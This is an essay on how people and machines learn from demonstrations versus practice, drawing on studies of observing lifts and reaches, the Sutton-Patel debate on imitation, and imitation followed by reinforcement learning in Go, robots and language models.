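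They took 480 million tokens of mathematical web text and cut it into passages of about eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a larger model, then wrote down the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage. They trained a small model with 1.1 billion parameters on the text and these inferred thoughts together, marking the thoughts so that it could tell them apart from the text. For comparison, they trained the same model on other versions of the data, with the same total amount of training. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved on two sets of maths problems, of which GSM8K is the easier:

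| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Much more original text, without repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Comparing the first and last rows overstates the effect of inferring thoughts. GPT-4o-mini was much better at maths than the small model, and some of its ability would have passed into anything it wrote. The paraphrases with added reasoning had the same advantage and account for about two thirds of the gain on MATH. The remaining six points are better evidence that thoughts help most when they accompany the text they explain.

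In a second experiment, the small model learned from a starter set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then wrote its own. For each passage $X$ it produced four candidate thoughts $Z$ and chose among them with weights

$$w=\frac{p(Z,X)}{q(Z\mid X)},$$

where $p(Z,X)$ is the probability the model gives to the thought and the passage together, and $q(Z\mid X)$ is how readily it produces that thought after seeing the passage. This favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage easy to predict. Training on the chosen thoughts produced a better model, which wrote better thoughts, and the gains continued for at least three rounds.

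Nobody checked whether the original writers had reasoned this way, and for learning maths it may not matter. A step in a proof either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, so a capable reader can often reconstruct reasoning that works. But nobody can work out from a picture of a closed cup whether there is coffee in it, however well they reason.

### Mistakes

People who collect demonstrations usually want good ones, so the data contains few failures or corrections, and a policy cloned from it has few examples of how to recover. Research on lifting suggests another drawback of leaving out mistakes, because they can reveal things that skilled performance doesn't.

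A person who knows how heavy an object is adjusts their force in advance, and skilled lifts of light and heavy objects tend to take about the same time. A person who guesses wrong either jerks the object upwards or struggles to get it off the table, and anyone watching learns something about its weight. In an experiment by Buckingham and colleagues, people about to lift a surprisingly light object benefited from watching someone else misjudge it, but not from watching skilled lifts. *Observation of Both Skilled and Erroneous Object Lifting Can Improve Predictive Force Scaling in the Observer* found that watching either kind of lift can help. Its participants had handled the objects beforehand and knew what sort of lifts they would see, which may have helped them notice the subtler cues in a skilled lift.

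If this applies to robots, a dataset of only smooth, confident lifts would lack some of the best visible evidence about weight. The operator who remembers which cups she filled is a poor source of this evidence because she makes no mistakes.

### What people see in a lift

A person watching someone lift a cup can't see the force applied or read the lifter's thoughts. But people are fairly good at judging an object's weight from the way someone lifts it, and they use that judgment in their own actions.

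Kopnarski, Rudisch and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the invisible*, asked 20 pairs of people to hand an object across a table. Its weight varied unpredictably between 400, 700 and 1,000 grams, and its appearance did not reveal the weight. The researchers measured how fast each person's grip tightened at first, which reflects the weight that the person expects. The givers had no clue to the weight, and their grip tightened at about the same rate for all three weights (104, 103 and 106 newtons per second). The receivers had watched the giver lift the object, and their grip tightened faster when it was heavier.

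The adjustment was small. The receivers' average rose from 78 newtons per second for the lightest object to 85 for the middle one, a 9% increase for an object 75% heavier. The receivers also touched the object before they took its full weight, so they could have got some of the information by touch. The researchers tried to limit this by counting only the first peak in each grip.

To choose a grip based on what they saw, the receivers needed to know how people move when they lift something heavy and how hard to squeeze a heavy object. They had a lifetime of practice with both. They had also held these particular objects dozens of times during the experiment, so they could compare each giver's movement with the weight they then felt. A video of the giver records only the movement.

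Other studies have looked for the role of bodily experience more directly. Albergoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Sensorimotor expertise influences perceptual weight judgments during observation of a sport-specific gesture*, showed people videos of a powerlifter raising a barbell at 80%, 90% or 100% of his maximum, with the number of discs hidden. After each video, viewers answered yes or no to a question about the weight. The table gives the median percentage of correct answers at the two lower weights:

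| Viewers | 80% of maximum | 90% of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 18 powerlifters | 87.5 | 58.3 |
| 15 CrossFit athletes | 83.3 | 41.7 |
| 23 people with no weightlifting experience | 75.0 | 41.7 |

The powerlifters did better than the novices at both weights. At 100% there was no difference, probably because the lifter was visibly trembling. Albergoni and colleagues attribute the advantage to the powerlifters' own motor systems, but they didn't measure brain activity, and parts of their data fit that explanation poorly. The CrossFit athletes also practise this lift, yet they did not differ significantly from the novices. Among the powerlifters, those with more years of practice were no more accurate. Powerlifters also watch each other lift, whereas the novices reported no experience of watching this lift, so the advantage could have come from visual experience.

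Sciutti, Patanè and Sandini (2019), in *Development of visual perception of others' actions*, had 63 children aged 6 to 10 and 21 adults judge weights from videos of someone lifting objects. Six-year-olds could tell different weights apart, but even ten-year-olds were less accurate than adults. A child's height predicted accuracy better than age did. That would make sense if children judge a lift partly by what their own bodies can do, but the correlation can't establish this.

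None of these studies cleanly separates what people learn by lifting from what they learn by watching others lift. But watching alone could at most teach someone to recognise a heavy object. To know how hard to squeeze it, they need to have felt the squeeze, which video doesn't record. A person who learns a grip from footage is therefore also drawing on their own experience of gripping things, and a model that fails to learn it from the same footage may still have extracted everything the footage contains.

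A model can learn some of the same things from recordings of other people's hands. FACT was trained on 2,000 hours of video of hands at work, paired with the force on their fingers, and this improved its performance on tasks where touch matters. Researchers could separately test whether such a model could judge a cup's weight from the way a stranger lifts it, using the videos they have shown to people.

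People have no such advantage with the tail light or the prize. Someone watching the drone's footage can't see the light, but they know that cars have brake lights and would guess that the driver saw one. Someone who has watched an expert open the right box ten times in a row still doesn't know where the prize is, but they would realise that the expert had been told and would probably ask.

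## What people add to watching: practice, feedback and teaching

Besides asking questions, people who have watched a demonstration usually try the task, see how it went and get help from someone who can already do it. In some experiments, people only watch, which gives an idea of how much watching contributes on its own.

### Learning an act without performing it

In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura showed 66 nursery-school children a film in which an adult attacked a Bobo doll, an inflatable figure that stands up again after a blow. In one version someone rewarded the adult afterwards, in another someone punished him, and in the third nothing happened. Each child then played alone with a doll and other toys. Children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacks than the others did, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso.

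Bandura then offered the children stickers and juice for each of the adult's acts they could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. Nearly all the children could imitate the adult, according to Macmillan's *Imitating the Actions of Others*, part of a psychology textbook.

So the children who had held back had learned the acts without performing them or being rewarded. Miller and Dollard had argued in 1941 that children learn by observation only if they copy the act and are rewarded for it. Bandura's result suggests that rewards mainly affect whether children show what they have learned.

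But nursery-school children already know how to hit and kick. They learned which familiar movements to use on the doll. Someone who wants to crack an egg with one hand may need a movement they can't yet make.

### Learning to resist a force

Mattar and Gribble (2005), in *Motor Learning by Observing*, tested whether watching can also teach people how hard to push. Volunteers steered a cursor to eight targets by moving the end of a robot arm. They first made 96 movements without interference. The robot could then push the hand sideways, bending a straight reach into a curve, and it pushed harder when the hand moved faster. With practice, people learn to push back by the right amount and their reaches straighten.

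Twelve volunteers watched a video of someone learning to reach against a clockwise push, 12 watched someone learning to reach against a counterclockwise push, and 12 rested. All 36 then had to reach against a clockwise push for the first time. At first, those who had watched the clockwise push made paths 23% less curved than those who had rested, while those who had watched the counterclockwise push made paths 18% more curved.

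Extra motivation or a better idea of the task would have helped both groups, so neither explains why watching the opposite force made people perform worse. Another 12 people watched someone struggle with a force that changed at random from one reach to the next. They did no better than people who had watched nothing, so seeing curved movements wasn't enough. Recordings from four arm and shoulder muscles showed no activity during watching, so people probably weren't secretly practising. They also seemed unaware of what they had learned. Only 14 of the 36 people asked could correctly say whether the force they felt was the one in the video, which is about what guessing would give.

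The video doesn't show any forces, so the observers must have inferred them. Mattar and Gribble suggest that the observer's brain assumes the person wanted to move in a straight line and treats the bend as an error. In their account, the brain then works out what push would bend an arm's path that way and finds the muscle commands that would cancel it. This takes detailed knowledge of how an arm responds to force, which the observers had from a lifetime of using their own arms.

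To find out whether the motor system was involved, the researchers gave other volunteers a task to do while they watched. Adding up numbers made no significant difference, and these volunteers' first reaches were still about 21% less curved. Slowly moving the arm in circles cut the benefit to about 10%, although the same circling without a video had no effect on later reaching. So the learning seems to use something that moving the arm also uses. That could be the motor system, as Mattar and Gribble conclude, but moving the arm also produces sensations. In a later experiment, electrically stimulating a nerve in the arm disrupted the same kind of learning, which suggests that bodily sensation is involved too, but none of these results identify mirror neurons as the cause.

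In a follow-up, Brown, Wilson and colleagues found that observers learned most from watching reaches with large errors, much as people can learn from seeing someone misjudge a weight. Seeing only some bad reaches also helped.

### Watching the same clip twenty times

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, tested whether more watching teaches more. They showed people a short clip of a skilled performance either once or 20 times in a row. In one experiment, the clip showed a dart hitting the bull's-eye. Some of the 193 participants predicted their score for a single throw, and the others threw a dart. In another, 100 people predicted how well strangers would rate their moonwalk, then performed it on camera. In a third, 270 people predicted their score in a computer game, then played it by tracing a curved path on a track pad that reversed their movements.

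| Task | Predicted, after 1 viewing | Predicted, after 20 | Actual, after 1 viewing | Actual, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dart throw (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rating from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (% correct) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The extra viewings raised people's expectations in all three tasks but didn't significantly improve their performance in any. The 95% confidence intervals don't exclude a small benefit, of up to 5 points at darts, 0.3 on the moonwalk rating or 7 points in the game, but people's predictions rose by 9, 1.3 and 11.

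Reading about a skill doesn't seem to inflate confidence as watching does. In an experiment with 1,003 people, repeatedly watching someone pull a tablecloth from under a set of dishes made people more confident that they could do it, but reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds did not. Kardas and O'Brien argue that this is because repeated viewing makes the steps clearer but gives no idea of how they feel to perform. In their last experiment, people who had watched a juggler became less sure of their progress once they held the pins themselves.

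These results are consistent with the force experiment. Kardas and O'Brien compared many viewings with one, so their comparison doesn't show what people learned from the first viewing. Their clips also showed the same successful performance every time, whereas Mattar and Gribble's volunteers saw a person make mistakes and gradually correct them. Those volunteers had already used the robot arm and only had to adjust a movement they had made all their lives.

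### Sutton and Patel on imitation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks that trying things matters far more than watching. He argued about this with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, an interview published in September 2025. Sutton answered "No, of course not" when Patel suggested that children begin by imitating.

Sutton says that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples. An infant may want to make the same sound as an adult, but nobody shows it which movements produce that sound. In his view animals learn in two basic ways, by prediction and by trial and error, and "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He also doesn't think that supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct answer, happens in nature. He considers school an exception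 that comes late, and notes that squirrels learn without it. He concludes that language models start in the wrong place, because they learn what a person did in a situation instead of finding out what happens when they act.

Patel answered with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live on seals in the Arctic, a hunter has to make bait, find the seal and process the meat so that it isn't poisonous. No one could work all this out alone, so people have to copy their elders and make small changes, and the knowledge builds up over generations.

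Sutton said he thought about this the same way, but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". This concession matters much more for explaining how people came to hunt seals than for explaining what people share with squirrels. Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. A contribution to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly attributes the disagreement to Patel thinking of science and engineering while Sutton was thinking of infants.

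### How the claims hold up

When Patel said that children watch people and copy them, Sutton asked about the first six months. The evidence on early infancy supports Sutton. The most thorough study of newborns found no imitation, and infants reliably mimic positive expressions only from about five to seven months.

Patel's example was a baby trying to make the sounds its mother makes. Goldstein and Schwade tested something close to this in *Social Feedback to Infants' Babbling Facilitates Rapid Phonological Learning* (2008). They had mothers of nine-month-olds respond with particular kinds of sound, either right after the baby babbled or at unrelated times. The babies began to babble in the pattern they heard only when the responses immediately followed their own sounds. They needed an example, as Patel would expect, but they also had to try something and get a reaction, as Sutton would expect.

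Sutton's claim that imitation isn't a basic process fits the associative account, which holds that the ability to imitate comes from ordinary learning. But an ability can be important without being basic. He went too far in saying that psychologists' ideas about learning include "nothing like imitation", since Bandura's work on imitation is a famous counterexample. The force experiment also poses a problem for him, because its volunteers adjusted their muscles to a force they had never felt, with no trials of their own. He could fairly reply that they learned to predict what the robot would do, and that years of trial and error had taught them how their arms work. But that reply makes learning from someone else's mistakes part of one of his basic processes.

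Sutton's claim that no one gives us the correct action is true of muscle movements, and is close to the correspondence problem. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he gives the example of a pupil who is told that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say it. Javed, his former student, adds that he would make a different sound if he moved his tongue exactly as Sutton does. This argument applies fully to a robot that learns from video of people, but not to a robot that learns from teleoperation logs, which contain commands for its own controller, or to a language model, which can output exactly the token a writer chose.

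Patel's argument shows that people have to learn from others, but they can do so without imitating them. A novice hunter could learn a lot by examining someone's finished bait or listening to instructions, just as groups in the spaghetti experiments built better towers after seeing only a finished one. Copying the procedure matters most when a learner can't see what a step is for and can't safely find out. For example, someone who skips the step that makes the meat safe may die. Children's readiness to copy steps that seem useless would help them in such cases.

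The two have since moved closer. In October 2025, Patel wrote in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that he understood Sutton's position better, but still saw imitation as continuous with reinforcement learning and complementary to it. Sutton left the AI company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time, as Constantin reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). He and Javed founded Oak Lab. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, recorded after that, Sutton calls learning from others "extremely important" but still denies that it is supervised learning. Javed says they don't object to training on human data first, only to keeping the model's weights fixed once people start using it. Sutton agrees that prior knowledge and learning don't conflict in principle, but says that people fond of human knowledge have neglected learning in practice.

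### Practice after imitation in machines

The history of Go programs supports both men. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network for their program AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results. After this practice, it won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only learned to imitate human moves.

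AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it started from random play and, after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was stronger within a day of training.

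Go suits this method unusually well. The program has the exact rules, can play millions of games without breaking anything, and always gets the result. By contrast, a robot that began with random movements would break many eggs before it got one into a bowl. Sutton says in the 2026 podcast that a Go program can compute what each move will do, whereas a system in the physical world has to learn what its actions do.

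A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why imitation is such a useful start. Suppose a task takes ten decisions with ten options each, only one of which is right, and the learner earns a reward only if it gets all ten right. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability

$$0.1^{10},$$

or once in ten billion attempts. If imitation raises the chance of each correct decision to 0.8, the policy succeeds with probability $0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$, so about one attempt in nine earns a reward that practice can build on. If practice then raises the 0.8 to 0.98, the success rate becomes 82%. This is roughly what happened in Minecraft, where practice alone achieved almost nothing and practice after imitation produced diamond pickaxes.

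Robots now show similar gains. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model on a single demonstration for each of ten long simulated tasks, and it succeeded about 17% of the time. After it practised with a reward only for finishing the task, its success rate rose to about 92%. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined demonstrations, human corrections and reinforcement learning on real robots. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, their policies succeeded about twice as often on average as policies trained only by imitation, and worked 1.8 times as fast. People can't demonstrate that speed by teleoperation if they can't drive the robot that fast themselves.

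Language models are trained in the same sequence. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues started with a model trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers to problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on a US mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training gives the model the goal that Sutton found missing, at least for such problems. He accepted in the 2025 interview that a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

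It is less clear how much of the new performance is new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Models with reinforcement training did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. In these cases the rewards seem to have worked partly as Bandura's stickers did, by bringing out what the learner could already do. That finding may not hold for later models with far more reinforcement training, and it clearly doesn't hold for AlphaGo Zero, which had no earlier skill to bring out.

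In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow language models, with large-scale imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulation. Javed objects to simulation because engineers have to build it, test it against reality and fix it, so the robot can practise only what they thought to include. He would prefer the robot to learn its own model of the world and correct that model as it goes.

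### A child's hours and a dataset's hours

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about

$$12\times 365\times 4 = 17{,}520$$

waking hours by the age of four. The table of datasets that Ma and colleagues compiled for HumanScale includes Egocentric-100K, with 100,405 hours of video from head cameras, and HumanNet, with a million hours. More than 800,000 hours of HumanNet are first-person video, equivalent to the waking lives of about 46 four-year-olds. Whatever robots lack, it isn't hours of video.

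The hours differ in kind, though, because Egocentric-100K shows 14,228 factory workers for an average of seven hours each. A model therefore sees many people briefly and doesn't follow any one of them for long. Ma and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 hours of robot recordings are publicly available, slightly more than the child's total. But those hours come from many different robots, and human operators mostly decided what the robots did.

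Perhaps children see better material than models do. Researchers have tested this by training models on recordings from cameras worn on children's heads. The SAYCam project recorded three children for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues used 61 hours of recordings from one of these children, about 1% of the child's waking time over the period. They trained a network to match video frames with what people were saying at that moment.

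The network learned a fair number of words. When it had to choose which of four pictures from the child's recordings matched a word such as "ball", it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the child-trained network scored only 35%.

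In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained vision models on about 200 hours of video from one child's perspective, without speech. The best models reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

BabyView has sharper video from more children. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Xiang and colleagues (2024) trained models of vision and language on the first release, which contained 493 hours. The models improved with more data but did worse than models trained on datasets that people had selected for training, especially at vision. So video from a child's viewpoint doesn't seem to be unusually good training material for current methods.

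These models learn to recognise things and don't have to pick anything up. They also benefit from the child's choices in the recordings, though they can't make any themselves. The camera points where the child turned, often at something the child has just picked up, and adults often talk about whatever the child is looking at.

### Acting and getting a response

Making the choices seems to matter in itself. Held and Hein (1963, *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for some time each day in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around, and a harness and pivot carried the other along the same path in a small basket. Both saw much the same thing, but only the one that walked learned to put out its paws when a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. The carried kittens caught up after a couple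 of days of moving freely in the light. They may have paid less attention during the rides, but the result fits the idea that an animal has to pair its own movement commands with what it sees.

A child can also choose an action to find something out. A toddler who wonders whether a bowl will break can drop it, then drop it again from higher up if still unsure. A model trained on video can learn only from the drops that other people made for their own reasons. If its videos show a thousand bowls being set down gently on a table, it may still predict poorly what happens when a bowl misses the table and falls.

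A live person can also help an infant learn. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003), nine-month-old American infants had 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. Afterwards, they could tell apart two Mandarin speech sounds better than infants who had heard only English. Another group watched the same speakers and material on video and showed no measurable learning. Both groups heard a similar amount of Mandarin, but a live speaker can look at what the infant is looking at and wait until the infant is paying attention.

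Csibra and Gergely's idea that infants treat some demonstrations as lessons applies well beyond the head touch. In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), they argue that infants expect such lessons to hold generally, and that the sing-song voice people use with babies is one signal that a lesson is coming. Such signals would help learners work out what to take from a demonstration. If a friend catches your eye and taps the rim of the bowl before cracking the egg, you can tell that the rim matters and the phone in their other hand doesn't.

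The evidence that infants are especially sensitive to teaching is mixed. In *Gaze Following in Human Infants Depends on Communicative Signals* (2008), Senju and Csibra found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first looked at them or spoken to them in the voice adults use with babies. But in *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014), Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues found that infants of the same age followed an adult's gaze just as well after the adult had shivered. Infants may follow the gaze of anyone who has caught their attention, but adults who teach do catch it, and at useful moments.

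A teacher can also watch the pupil. If you hit the egg too hard, your friend can tell you to hit it more gently and skip the parts you got right. Some training methods use similar feedback. In DAgger, an expert shows what to do in the situations that the learner's own actions led to, and in other methods people correct robots when they fail. A teacher in a recorded lesson can point at the rim of the bowl, but can't respond to the mistakes of a model later trained on the recording.
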